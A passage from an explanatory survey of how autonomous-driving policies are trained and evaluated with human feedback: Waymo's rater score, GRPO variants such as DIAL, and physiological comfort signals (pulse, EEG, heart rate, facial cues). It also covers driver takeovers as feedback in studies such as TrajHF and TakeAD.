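
Raters can deduct more points if a trajectory has several faults. They give scores instead of choosing between pairs, but they score three trajectories for each scene, so the scores also rank them. Xu and colleagues released the roughly 1,400 scores for the 479 validation segments and withheld those for the test segments.

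Comfort isn't one of the five criteria. The braking criterion covers part of it, but a braking fault counts only half as much as a safety fault. Xu and colleagues argue that comfort should come second when a car has to avoid an accident, which is reasonable for the emergencies in this dataset. The reaction-time criterion also helps passengers because it penalises a car that brakes late for a pedestrian, whereas NAVSIM's comfort test would pass it. No criterion covers sharp steering unless a rater considers it unsafe.

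### How a new plan gets its score

A new policy will seldom produce exactly the trajectories that people rated, so the *Rater Feedback Score* (RFS) compares the policy's planned position with those of the three rated trajectories at 3 and 5 seconds. A rectangular *trust region* surrounds each rated position. For a car that starts at 11 m/s or faster, the region extends 4 metres ahead and behind and 1 metre to either side at 3 seconds, and 7.2 metres ahead and behind and 1.8 metres to either side at 5 seconds. These distances shrink by half for very slow cars.

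A plan inside the region gets the full rating $s$ of that trajectory. Outside it, the score falls quickly:

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)}$$

Here $d$ is the plan's distance from the rated position divided by the region's size in the same direction, using the direction with the larger ratio. The plan's score at each time is the highest it gets from any of the three rated trajectories. The final score is the average of the scores at 3 and 5 seconds, with a minimum of 4.

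Suppose a car starts at 15 m/s and the raters gave 10 to a trajectory that slows gently. After 3 seconds, a new plan is 3 metres ahead of that trajectory, which is inside the region, so it scores 10. After 5 seconds it is 9 metres ahead, so $d$ is 9/7.2, or 1.25, and the score is 5.6. If the other two rated trajectories are too far away to raise the score, the final score is 7.8.

Because the score depends only on the car's positions after 3 and 5 seconds, it can miss very uncomfortable driving. For example, raters might give a 10 to the smooth six-second lane change described earlier. A new plan, which they never saw, might wait 1.5 seconds and then make the smooth three-second one. Both plans put the car exactly halfway across the 3.5 metres after 3 seconds, and their positions after 5 seconds are about 10 centimetres apart. If the forward speed is the same, the new plan also scores 10,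 although its peak sideways acceleration is 2.4 m/s² instead of 0.61.

Because the minimum score is 4, a plan that matches a trajectory rated 1 gets the same score as a plan that resembles none of the three rated trajectories, even if the second plan is a sensible option that the raters didn't pick.

Xu and colleagues checked the score, RFS, by training policies that they expected to get progressively better at unusual scenes. RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they added training on the new dataset, more cameras and several attempts per scene. Across 19 outside entries, RFS was only mildly related to distance from the recorded path. WayNet was among the closest to the recorded paths but scored much lower than most on RFS. The score therefore measures something that plain imitation misses, but the researchers didn't ask passengers whether they agreed with it in either test.

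### Training on the rater score

Two of the entries used GRPO with different rewards. Poutine trained on the rater score and reached 7.986, while AutoVLA trained on distance from the recorded path and reached 7.556. RL helped the two systems by different amounts, which Xu and colleagues attribute mostly to the choice of reward, although the systems also used different training data.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, argue that RL on this score often achieves little because the policy lacks variety. A policy trained on one recorded trajectory per scene may produce 16 versions of the same manoeuvre. If they all fall in the same trust region, they get the same score and GRPO learns nothing.

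GRPO also exaggerates small differences in reward, because it divides by the standard deviation. Four nearly identical plans that score 8.1, 8.0, 8.0 and 7.9 get the same advantages as the four very different trajectories in the earlier junction example, whose rewards were 2, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO would therefore reinforce a trivial difference in position as strongly as the difference between yielding and not yielding.

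To measure how much the lack of variety matters, Lu and colleagues had four existing policies each attempt every scene 128 times, and kept each policy's attempt with the highest rater score. All four still averaged below the recorded human driving, which scored 8.13. RL can only shift a policy toward driving it already produces, so better training alone was unlikely to close this gap.

Their method, DIAL, gives the policy a label for the kind of manoeuvre it should plan. There are eight labels:

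- cruise
- accelerate
- slow down
- change lanes left
- change lanes right
- turn left
- turn right
- make a U-turn

Simple rules assign these labels to the recorded trajectories based on changes in speed, heading and sideways position. The best of 128 attempts, 16 for each of the eight manoeuvres, averaged 9.14.

During RL, DIAL plans two trajectories for each manoeuvre, so GRPO ranks a group of 16 with real differences between them. If a pedestrian stepped out, the group would include both braking and carrying on, and one could get a higher rating than the other. On the road, where no ratings are available, a small classifier chooses the manoeuvre based on the scene.

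Lu and colleagues trained on 338 rated scenes and tested on another 100. The average score on the test scenes rose from about 7.7 to 8.21. Four other systems trained on the same data gained at most 0.32. When they instead drew all 16 trajectories from one kind of manoeuvre, the score peaked at between 7.73 and 7.99, depending on how they chose the manoeuvre, and then declined. In one of these runs, the score kept rising on the training scenes while it fell on the test scenes.

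The 8.21 is probably somewhat optimistic, because the same 100 scenes were also the main basis for choosing which version of the policy to report. With so few scenes, some versions will do well partly by chance.

Lu and colleagues also changed the score in two ways for training. They checked positions at every second from 1 to 5, so that the plan couldn't stray without penalty between the two times the score normally checks. They also averaged over the rated trajectories, giving higher-rated ones more weight, because taking the maximum let the policy aim for whichever highly rated trajectory was easiest to match.

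Checking every second might still miss the sharp lane change in the earlier example, because it is within 0.6 metres of the gentle one at each check. Lu and colleagues could have added other penalties based on the trajectory's shape, but they set these to zero in the main experiments. DIAL therefore learned which manoeuvre raters wanted, but its training did little to encourage performing it smoothly.

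### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

The rater score is an *open-loop* test. The policy plans a trajectory for a recorded scene and the software scores the plan, but the car never drives it. In a *closed-loop* test, the car carries out its plan and then plans again from where it ends up, so its actions affect what follows. Xu and colleagues chose open-loop testing because realistically simulating what the cameras would see takes too many resources. NAVSIM falls between the two, because it simulates the car's motion but the policy never replans.

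An open-loop test can measure how smooth a single plan is, but passengers feel the combined result of many plans. Suppose a car approaching a crosswalk makes a new plan every half-second, and each plan is to wait one second and then brake gently. The car carries out only the first half-second of each plan before replacing it, so it never reaches the gentle braking. In an open-loop test, each plan would look gentle. A closed-loop test would show the car reaching the crosswalk at full speed, or braking hard at the last moment because it was too late to stop gently.

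Closed-loop tests can also run long enough to calculate a motion sickness dose. They can show whether a cyclist has to stop for the car, but only if the simulated cyclist behaves like a real one.

Some studies, such as *DriveReward* (2026), use both kinds of test. *DriveReward* tests its policies on NAVSIM and on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, which reports comfort separately from success and efficiency. But a simulator has no passengers, so Bench2Drive has to calculate comfort from the car's motion, and its score has the same weaknesses as other handwritten comfort rules. Wang and colleagues' lane-change experiments were also closed-loop and could in principle have measured jerk or other drivers' reactions, but they report results on the gap ahead and the car's position across the road.

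### What the studies measured

Between them, these studies measured agreement with people's judgements and driving behaviour in a simulator. None measured people riding in a car.

| Study | What people judged | What improved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sadigh and colleagues | Pairs of simulated trajectories | Speed of learning the reward |
| Katz and colleagues | 175 simulated pairs per person, 15 people | Prediction of each person's choices |
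| Wang and colleagues | 6,000 sets of simulated clips | Match to the preferred gap in a simulator |
| Rahimi and Alahi | Predicted paths in about 1,500 real scenes | Accuracy of predictions |
| Lu and colleagues | Three plans per scene, rated by Waymo's raters | Rater score on 100 real scenes |

The people in these studies also answered different questions. Katz and colleagues asked which trajectory a car should follow, Wang and colleagues asked which lane change matched the viewer's own style, and Waymo gave its raters a list of faults to look for. None of them asked which car people would rather ride in. An aggressive driver might well choose a late lane change when thinking as a driver, but an early one when imagining themselves in the back seat.

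## Can the rider's body supply the missing feedback?

A wristband can record a passenger's pulse for a whole ride without asking her anything. If her pulse changed whenever the car frightened her, developers would have feedback on every moment of the drive, including moments she had forgotten by the end. Researchers have trained simulated cars on people's pulse and brain activity, and have looked for signs of discomfort in pupils, skin and faces. Most of these signals track *arousal*, the body's general state of alertness. To use them as feedback, researchers usually have to assume that an aroused passenger dislikes what the car is doing. Experiments that also asked passengers how they felt cast doubt on this assumption.

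### A plan to read preferences from heart rate

The system that Sun and colleagues proposed as an alternative to frame-by-frame feedback has four steps.

1. **Put people in the simulation.** A person wears a virtual-reality headset and uses a steering wheel and pedals to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The automated car shares the road with her. A language model plays other drivers and pedestrians, and can replace her when nobody is available.
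2. **Record her reactions.** A wristband measures her heart rate once a second and the electrical conductance of her skin, which rises with sweat, four times a second. A gaze tracker follows her eyes and a camera films her.
3. **Turn the recordings into preferences.** If her heart rate rises significantly during a manoeuvre, the language model can mark the manoeuvre as disliked. Smooth, confident handling of the car can count as a positive preference.
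4. **Train the policy.** RLHF refines an already trained policy on these preferences, with the usual penalty for straying too far from it.

The paper demonstrates only the language model, running in the simulator. The model suggests how to overtake a slower car, tells a crashed car to back away from a building, and advises a human driver to keep her distance. Sun and colleagues report no trained reward model and no results from riders. They planned to test the system with data from streets in Harlem and New Brunswick.

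The third step is underspecified. A raised heart rate is a response to one manoeuvre, but the Bradley-Terry formula requires a comparison between two trajectories. A simulator could replay the scene with the car driving differently, but Sun and colleagues don't describe doing so. The person whose heart rate is measured may also be driving another car. If her heart races when the automated car cuts in front of her, that is evidence about how its driving affects other drivers. This could help with failures to yield, but it doesn't show how the ride feels to a passenger in the automated car.

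Sun and colleagues also include the bodily readings among the policy's inputs, so a car built exactly to their formula would need someone to wear the sensors even after training.

### Training a car on a driver's pulse

An earlier experiment, *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018), avoided that last problem by training a network to predict the bodily signal, in this case the pulse in a fingertip, from camera images. When someone is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the extremities to the muscles and vital organs, so each pulse in the finger gets weaker. In one recording, a driver turned sharply to avoid an obstacle and hit a wall, and the driver's pulse had begun to weaken before the collision. A reward based on this signal could penalise the approach to a crash as well as the crash, which would help with credit assignment.

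Four people each drove for about 20 minutes through a simulated maze of walls and ramps, with a sensor on one finger. McDuff and Kapoor rescaled each person's pulse strength to run from 0 to 1 and trained a network to predict it from the view through the windscreen. It predicted weaker pulses near walls and in tight turns. They then used the prediction as part of the reward for a simulated car:

$$\hat r = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\tilde r$$

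Here $r$ is a reward for the task, such as keeping up speed, and $\tilde r$ is the predicted pulse strength. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25 and the predicted pulse is 0.7 in an open corridor and 0.3 beside a wall. Driving beside the wall then lowers the total reward by $0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.3$ at each step, so the task reward there has to be 1.2 higher to compensate.

On average over ten training runs, cars trained with a mixture of the two rewards learned faster and drove longer before crashing than cars trained with the task reward alone. A value of 0.25 for $\lambda$ worked well. Cars trained with the pulse reward alone stayed safe by hardly moving.

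Some of the benefit may have come from giving the car a positive reward at every step, whether or not the reward reflected the pulse. A crash ended the episode, so even a constant positive reward would encourage the car to avoid crashing. McDuff and Kapoor partly tested this by replacing the pulse prediction with a reward that rose with the distance to the nearest wall. That reward was also positive at every step, but the car trained on the pulse prediction did better. They suggest that the pulse-predicting network had learned more about the situation, such as the danger of turning too fast in a confined space.

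In another version, the pulse reward faded during training and contributed less than 2% of the total reward by the 95th episode. The car crashed later in each episode than with a fixed mixture, because it learned to avoid walls before it learned to drive fast. Fading makes sense for a signal that helps a beginner avoid accidents, but a reward for passenger comfort couldn't fade in the same way, because the finished policy still has to balance comfort against speed.

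The four participants were also driving. A driver's pulse may weaken because steering through a narrow gap is difficult, and a passenger doesn't have to steer.

### Predicting a brain response to braking

The same problem affects a more recent experiment with brain activity. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp (*electroencephalography*, or EEG). They looked for the *P300*, or P3, a peak that typically appears 300 to 500 milliseconds after something unexpected happens.

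The researchers recruited 32 people but analysed data from only 20, because the other 12 got motion sickness from the virtual-reality headset or didn't engage enough with the task. The participants followed a car that travelled at up to 8 m/s and braked without warning. They knew that another car was close behind them, so they couldn't just stay far behind the car in front. In separate control sessions, the automation handled the accelerator and brake, and the participants only steered.

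The response was much larger when people had to brake for themselves. Zhuang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of mental effort. The control sessions were much more like being a passenger, so the experiment suggests that the response is weaker in passengers, whose comfort the reward should represent.

The researchers divided the braking events into those with a strong response and those with a weak one, choosing the threshold so that the training data split about evenly. A small network then learned to predict which group an event belonged to from a sequence of images of the scene. It was right 82% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. During RL, the reward at each step was

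$$r_t = -\hat y(s_t) + \text{terms for collisions, stopping and following distance}$$

where $\hat y(s_t)$ is the predicted probability that scene $s_t$ would produce a strong response. A collision cost 100.

The brain term depends on the scene but not on the car's action. Suppose two cars are equally far behind a car that starts to brake, and one brakes at 2 m/s² and the other at 6 m/s². Both get the same brain penalty at that moment. The car that brakes harder then has a larger gap, so its later penalties will be smaller if the network has learned that close cars produce strong responses. None of the other terms penalises hard braking, so this reward could favour the rougher ride.

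Zhuang and colleagues measured collisions and progress with a driving score out of 100, which combines the share of the route completed with a penalty that multiplies the score by 0.6 for each collision. They trained each method five times. The table gives the average scores and their spread for four of the six methods.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
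| RL without human data | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Starting from copied human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| RL with a reward model trained on clip comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| RL with the predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The predicted brain response gave the highest average in both situations. In emergency braking, its advantage over RL without human data is large even allowing for the spread. Its 13-point lead over clip comparisons is much less certain, because a difference of that size could easily arise by chance with only five runs and spreads of 31 and 39.

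Comparing the 2,000 pairs of two-second clips took three people about 10 hours. The EEG participants drove for about four hours in total in the braking scenario, not counting the control sessions, the time to fit 64 electrodes or the people whose data the researchers discarded. The brain signal might therefore save some labelling time, but the current network works only for the kind of scenario it was trained on, so each new kind of event would need more recordings.

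Passengers show a P300 when they notice danger. In *Passenger hazard perception based on EEG signals for highly automated driving vehicles*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 15 people in a simulator with 14 automated driving situations, and 11 finished the experiment. The response appeared when a car cut in, but not when the neighbouring car stayed in its lane. A network distinguished high-risk from low-risk situations with 85% accuracy after weighting the two groups equally. But the researchers decided which situations were high-risk, and they distinguish noticing a hazard from judging how well the car can handle it. A passenger may notice a pedestrian running into the road and still be happy with how the car brakes.

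### The same response can mean interest

Zhuang and colleagues penalised the car for scenes that were likely to produce a P300, whereas *Towards personalized human AI interaction* (Shih, Jangraw and colleagues, 2017) had rewarded a car for such scenes nine years earlier.

Researchers wanted a car that would slow down when its passengers saw something interesting. In an earlier experiment, people had ridden through virtual streets while counting objects of a chosen category. A classifier used their brain activity, their pupil size and the time they spent looking at each object to predict which objects belonged to that category. Image-matching software then extended these predictions to objects the person hadn't seen.

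In the simulation, a car earned 3 points when it was near an object labelled as interesting and lost 1 point near any other object. It also had to stay between 5 and 60 metres behind the car in front. For eight of the ten people, the trained car kept the interesting objects in view longer, and the average gain was about 20%. The method failed for the other two because the classifier marked nearly every object as interesting.

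Both groups could choose a sensible sign for the reward because they knew what had caused the response. Shih and colleagues had told people what to look for, and Zhuang and colleagues had made the car in front brake. On an ordinary street, a passenger might show a P300 because a lorry pulled out or because she saw a friend on the pavement. A system that always treated the response as dislike would learn to avoid both situations, even though she might have liked the car to slow down when she saw her friend.

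### Heart rate fell when passengers were uncomfortable

To find out what a bodily signal means, researchers need to record how the passenger feels at the same time. In *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018) gave 40 people a hand lever and asked them to press it further the more uncomfortable they felt. The participants sat in the driver's seat of a simulator, but the steering wheel and pedals did nothing.

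Driving at 100 km/h, the automated car approached a lorry travelling at 80 km/h. It started braking only 9 metres away and came within 4.2 metres of the lorry. Each person experienced this approach three times in each of two sessions, about two months apart. They pressed the lever in 208 of the 240 approaches, for about eight seconds on average. The researchers compared the time when the lever was pressed with the ten seconds before and after.

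| Signal | Expected change | Change during discomfort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate | Rise | Fell |
| Variation between heartbeats | Fall | Fell |
| Pupil size | Widen | Widened |
| Blinking | Fall | Fell from 0.25 to 0.17 blinks per second |
| Skin conductance level | Rise | Almost no change |
| Body position | Pushed back | Pushed back |

The heart-rate result contradicts the example that Sun and colleagues give. A system that checked for a raised heart rate would have detected no dislike in the average approach, although passengers were using their hands to report discomfort.

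Beggiato and colleagues suggest that people's hearts slowed because they were preparing to act, as also happens before a golf putt. The participants may have wanted to brake even though their pedals didn't work. Someone in the back seat might react differently, and so might a passenger surprised by a sudden swerve, who has no time to prepare. The experiment shows that a developer can't assume heart rate will rise with discomfort, but it included only the approach to the lorry, so heart rate may not always fall either. Treating a falling heart rate as a sign of discomfort wouldn't work, because a passenger's heart rate can also fall when she relaxes.

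Participants' pupils widened as expected, but pupils respond mainly to light. The lorry was white, so the researchers estimated the brightness of the scene from a camera on the participants' glasses. The widening remained after they adjusted for brightness. They describe the adjustment as simple and imperfect. Adjusting for light would be harder on a real road, where a car can drive out of a tunnel into sunlight.

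Skin conductance may be more useful than the lorry experiment suggests. Radhakrishnan's thesis on drivers' bodily responses found that short-term changes in skin conductance tracked how uncomfortable people said they were during automated driving. Beggiato and colleagues had measured the overall level, which changes more slowly. They also measured it on the outside of the wrist, which is less sensitive than the fingers, and some participants may have worn the band too loosely.

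Facial movements showed a clearer pattern, but only on average. In *Multi-camera Face Tracking for Estimating User’s Discomfort with Automated Vehicle Operations*, Beggiato, Rauh and Krems (2021) filmed 81 people during the same approach to the lorry. While pressing the lever, people tended to press and stretch their lips, raise their upper eyelids and move their heads back. The researchers interpret these movements as signs of tension, surprise and attention. They caution that detecting discomfort in one person is still difficult because people differ in how much their faces show, and some may even react in the opposite direction.

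The simulator in these lorry experiments did not move, so participants could not feel the braking. The experiments tested how people respond to the sight of a dangerous gap, which is closer to perceived risk than to the discomfort of a jolt. Bodily signals are attractive partly because they might register motion that a person judging a video can't feel, but these experiments couldn't test that.

### Delays and shifting baselines

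Brain responses are quick enough to help with credit assignment. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the P300 appeared between 100 and 500 milliseconds after an event, depending on the person and the situation. That is a delay of one to five frames at ten frames a second, whereas a button press may come ten frames late.

Heart rate responds much more slowly. In the lorry experiment by Beggiato and colleagues, it reached its lowest level about halfway through the period of discomfort and stayed there until about five seconds after passengers released the lever. For an average period of eight seconds, that makes roughly nine seconds, or 90 frames, of low heart rate, more than half of it after the passenger had stopped reporting discomfort. These timings are approximate because the researchers averaged periods of different lengths, but a reward model trained on the raw signal would penalize a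 lot of driving that passengers hadn't reported as uncomfortable.

People's normal readings also differ. Researchers usually deal with this by converting each reading $x$ to a *z-score*, using the person's own average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose one passenger's heart rate averages 60 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 2, and another's averages 85 with a standard deviation of 5. If the first falls to 58 and the second to 80, both readings have a z-score of −1, so the researchers can treat the two changes as equally large.

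Beggiato and colleagues calculated z-scores separately for each approach to the lorry. This works for finding when discomfort starts and stops, but it would remove much of the information a reward model needs. Z-scores calculated within one ride always average zero, so if a passenger is tense throughout one ride and calm throughout another, the averages don't show which ride was better.

For a live system, Beggiato and colleagues suggest comparing each reading with the previous five or ten seconds. This comparison would catch a sudden change, but a passenger who stayed tense for a minute would soon look normal again. It would also miss the slow onset of carsickness.

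A developer could instead use one baseline for each person across several rides. *Measuring Drivers’ Physiological Response to Different Vehicle Controllers in Highly Automated Driving* (Radhakrishnan, Merat and Louw, 2020) recorded 24 people during manual driving and under four automated controllers, which would allow this. But baselines can drift. Skin conductance rose steadily during the lorry experiment, probably because people got warmer, so the second of two identical rides could look more stressful than the first. Developers would need to vary the order of the rides and correct for the trend.

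### Asking passengers to press

Since researchers use the hand lever to check what bodily signals mean, developers could also train a reward model on the lever readings. The lever gives continuous feedback, and its readings are clear because passengers know that pressing it means discomfort.

Lever readings are also fairly consistent over time. In *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026) had 28 people take the same simulated city drive twice, a year apart. The correlation between their average lever readings was 0.71, so the people who reported the most discomfort the first time mostly did so again. In a separate drive behind a lorry, the researchers had the car approach the lorry more closely in the second year, and people reported more discomfort.

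Passengers also used the lever to report discomfort that the car's motion might not explain. In the city drive, they were most uncomfortable at roadworks on a fast road, followed by approaches to red traffic lights. The researchers suggest that passengers may not have known whether the car had seen the red light. A reward model trained on lever readings could learn to reward slowing down earlier on these approaches, if its inputs included the light.

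However, seven of the 28 people never pressed the lever in the first city drive, and four of those didn't press it in the second either. They may have been comfortable throughout, or they may have needed to feel more discomfort before reporting it. Bodily signals could help tell these cases apart, but researchers would first have to establish what the signals meant for people who did use the lever.

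A 2022 experiment trained a car on this kind of deliberate feedback. Passengers took five three-minute rides in a simulated car that followed another vehicle, and pressed a force-sensing button harder the more uncomfortable they felt. The researchers rescaled each person's presses and fitted a smooth curve that predicted discomfort from the gap and the difference in speed between the two vehicles. They then used these predictions in RL to teach the car when to accelerate and brake.

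Reaction time matters less here than with a jolt, because gaps change slowly. If a car is closing on the one in front at 2 m/s, a press that comes one second late is recorded at a gap only 2 metres smaller than the one the rider reacted to. The smooth curve also reduces the effect of a single mistaken press.

The researchers trained separate controllers for an aggressive, a neutral and a conservative participant. On a simulated city drive, the controllers kept average gaps of about 31, 32 and 43 metres, respectively. When the participants rode with their own controllers, the aggressive and neutral participants pressed less than they had with a standard controller. The conservative participant slightly preferred the standard controller, which already kept a large distance.

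Comfort feedback alone did not produce acceptable driving. With no separate safety penalty, the trained car broke the researchers' limits on gap, speed difference and reversing 648 times in a test of about 23 minutes. Some of these violations were harmless, such as falling too far behind. The violations stopped when the researchers gave the safety penalty 50 times the weight of the comfort reward.

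The participants then took another ride with the same controllers, but this time warning lights came on when the car was driving too dangerously or too slowly. The aggressive and conservative participants pressed much less than before. Familiarity may have contributed, but the researchers think the lights corrected unreasonable expectations. If they are right, a passenger's discomfort can change even when the driving doesn't, and a reward model whose only input is the driving couldn't account for the change.

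### Who would have to wear the sensors?

McDuff and Kapoor point out that a camera can measure someone's pulse without touching her. That would solve the problem of loose wristbands, but a taxi could then record a passenger's pulse without her noticing. The recordings could contain signs of illness unrelated to the ride, and a camera in a shared car could record people who never agreed to take part.

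Developers can avoid much of this by recording volunteers and training a network to predict their responses from the scene, as McDuff and Kapoor did, and Zhuang and colleagues too. Ordinary passengers then don't have to wear sensors, and the car doesn't need to collect any data from their bodies. The disadvantage is that the car uses a reward based on the volunteers for every passenger. Zhuang and colleagues used 20 people, after excluding some who felt sick in the headset. McDuff and Kapoor's main driving results used a network trained on one man's pulse, although they report similar results with the other volunteers. A car that adapted to each passenger's own reactions would have to measure them or let the passenger report them with a lever.

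## What do takeovers reveal, and do people want the same ride?

Many cars steer and keep their distance automatically while a driver supervises. Engineers call it a *takeover* when the driver brakes, steers or switches the system off. Drivers do this on ordinary trips without wearing a sensor or holding a lever, and the car can record what it was doing and what the driver did instead. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. These cars save the 30 seconds before and after each takeover, and 11,162 recordings remained after the faulty ones were discarded.

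### What a takeover leaves out

A takeover suggests that something was bad enough for the driver to step in, but the problem may have nothing to do with comfort or safety. About 36% of the takeovers in Ren and colleagues' logs concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% avoiding obstacles. A driver who takes over because the car is about to miss a turn may have been comfortable until then.

Some takeovers aren't complaints about the car's driving. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They removed unclear cases and those where the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light or stop sign, which left 6,206 (38%).

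The recorded moment of a takeover can also be misleading. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system switched off. The driving after a takeover isn't necessarily a good example to copy either. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five, because the situation was already dangerous when the driver took over and braking takes time to work. A reward model that scored the seconds before a takeover as bad driving and the seconds after it as good would often give the higher score to the more dangerous period.

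Wang and Zhou found a pattern that may reflect how the drive felt. They fitted a formula to the way people braked after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving from situations before a takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the real car's driving produced more *looming* than the simulated driving did. Looming is the closing speed divided by the gap, so a car 20 metres away and closing at 5 m/s has a looming of 0.25 per second. Some drivers may take over because the car brakes later than a person would.

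Mild discomfort doesn't show up in takeover counts. Suppose a driver takes over when her discomfort reaches 7 on a ten-point scale. A software update that lowers the discomfort of a typical approach from 6 to 3 would make her trips much more pleasant, but it wouldn't change the number of takeovers because she wouldn't take over at either level. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi can't take over no matter how uncomfortable she gets.

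The record also shows only one alternative to the car's driving, and only once the driver takes over. If she brakes hard for a pedestrian, a developer can't tell from her braking whether she would have slowed gently five seconds earlier.

### Finding the scenes where style matters

Takeovers can still help developers find the parts of a drive worth labelling. Li and colleagues used them this way for TrajHF, a method from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several research institutions. Most driving reveals little about the driver's style. For example, overtaking a slow car on an open road is neither aggressive nor cautious, but using the oncoming lane to do it is clearly aggressive. They first had people search by hand for scenes that showed a clear style, which was inefficient.

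They then sorted takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and kept only those related to driving style. These cases helped them write rules or train models to find similar scenes in a much larger collection of recordings. Within each scene, software picked out *key frames*, where the car's speed or direction changed significantly. Timing matters because a label can come before the manoeuvre has started or when it is already under way. People checked a random sample of the results and could revise the definitions.

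Key frames avoid the delay of a button press because software finds them in a recording. But a rule that looks for changes in speed or direction works poorly for failures to yield. In the earlier example, where a car brakes too late for a pedestrian, the rule would pick the frame where braking starts, 1.5 seconds after the car should have slowed down. If a car cuts off a cyclist at a steady speed, the rule might find no key frame.

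The finished dataset had 4,489 clips with 78,041 frames, all showing aggressive driving. Li and colleagues then trained their policy with GRPO, using eight proposed trajectories for each scene. The reward for a trajectory $x$ was

$$R = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(x,\,x^{\text{human}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(x_{\text{end}},\,x^{\text{human}}_{\text{end}})$$

Here $x^{\text{human}}$ is a recorded human trajectory in the desired style, and $\ell$ is a distance that grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. The first term covers the whole trajectory, and the second covers only its end point. A perfect copy scores 0, and any other trajectory scores below 0.

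TrajHF has no learned reward model, although its title mentions RLHF. People influence its training by choosing which human driving it copies. Its reward also has the same weakness as imitation learning, because a jerky plan and a steady one score the same if they are equally far from the human path.

### What the annotators preferred

Li and colleagues did use human comparisons to test the result. They picked 199 test clips in which the original policy had departed noticeably from the aggressive style. For each clip, five professional annotators saw two trajectories, without knowing which policy had produced each, and chose the one that fitted the style better or called it a tie.

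The annotators rated the policy trained with RL as better than or equal to the original 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a policy trained on the same clips by ordinary imitation. Both figures count ties, which makes them look better than they are. Two identical policies would score 100% if everyone called every pair a tie, and choosing among the three answers at random would give 67%. A more informative measure is how often the annotators preferred the original, which was 25% of the time against the RL policy and 35% against the imitation policy. RL did better than imitation, but its advantage in ordinary traffic is probably smaller, because the clips were ones where the original did badly.

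The RL policy's proposed trajectories also became less varied. On the aggressive test clips, a measure of their variety fell from 0.36 to 0.26, while imitation raised it to 0.39. The RL policy's average proposal moved closer to the human path, from 1.49 to 1.12 metres away, but its closest proposal moved further away, from 0.77 to 0.88 metres. If the car is to choose among several proposals on the road, it may no longer have a gentle one to choose.

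Much of this loss may have been avoidable. Li and colleagues included a training term that keeps the policy likely to produce its original plans. When they made this term 100 times as strong, variety stayed at 0.36 and the average distance still fell to 1.18 metres. The annotators didn't judge that version, so it is unclear whether they would have found it as aggressive.

Aggressive driving is also an odd test of whether feedback can improve a ride. In one scene, the original policy stayed behind vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians or cyclists, while the trained one moved into the oncoming lane to pass them. The annotators judged whether such plans fitted the requested style, but nobody asked them whether they would want to ride in the car or cycle near it. The same method could presumably teach a gentle style from gentle examples, but Li and colleagues didn't try this.

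### Takeovers without a driver

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) turned takeovers into preference pairs. No public collection of real takeovers was available, so the paper used the CARLA simulator and replaced the human driver with PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that reads the exact positions of other road users from the simulator. PDM-Lite runs in the background while the policy drives. It takes control for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2.

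The policy then learns from these takeovers in two stages. The first, *dataset aggregation* (DAgger), adds the expert's actions to the training data so that the policy can imitate them. This directly addresses the drifting car described earlier, because the expert demonstrates how to recover from situations that the policy got itself into. The second stage uses SimPO, a variant of DPO. For each situation $x$, the expert's action $y_w$ is the winner and the policy's own most likely action $y_l$ is the loser:

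$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Unlike DPO, this formula has no reference policy, and it adds a margin $\gamma$ by which the winner should lead. Liu and colleagues skip further updates when the policy already ranks the expert's action first. They then collect new takeovers with the improved policy and repeat both stages.

Over four rounds, the policy's driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 61.8 to 71.4, and its success rate from 25% to 41%. Both stages contributed. In a comparison of the training methods, imitation alone reached a success rate of 30%, preference training alone 33%, and the two together 35%.

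Comfort rose only slightly, from 20.4 to 22.9, and four of the other systems compared scored above 43. Liu and colleagues argue that a car has to brake and swerve to get through difficult traffic, so comfort scores are only comparable between systems that drive about equally well. This is a fair point, since those four systems succeeded on fewer than 20% of routes. Among the systems that succeeded on more than 30%, TakeAD was the most comfortable.

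The choice of expert may also explain the small gain. The paper lists PDM-Lite's efficiency as 22.33 and its comfort as 213.47, which look swapped. If so, the expert's comfort score was only about two points higher than the original policy's, and copying it was unlikely to make the car much more comfortable. The expert also took over to prevent collisions or large steering errors, so its takeovers could not identify manoeuvres that were frightening but harmless.

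### Moving the correction earlier

TakeAD assumes that whoever takes over does the right thing, but real drivers often intervene too late or unnecessarily. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) criticises earlier methods for training only on the period after a takeover, which leaves the car with small safety margins. It adds language-based training on the period before the takeover.

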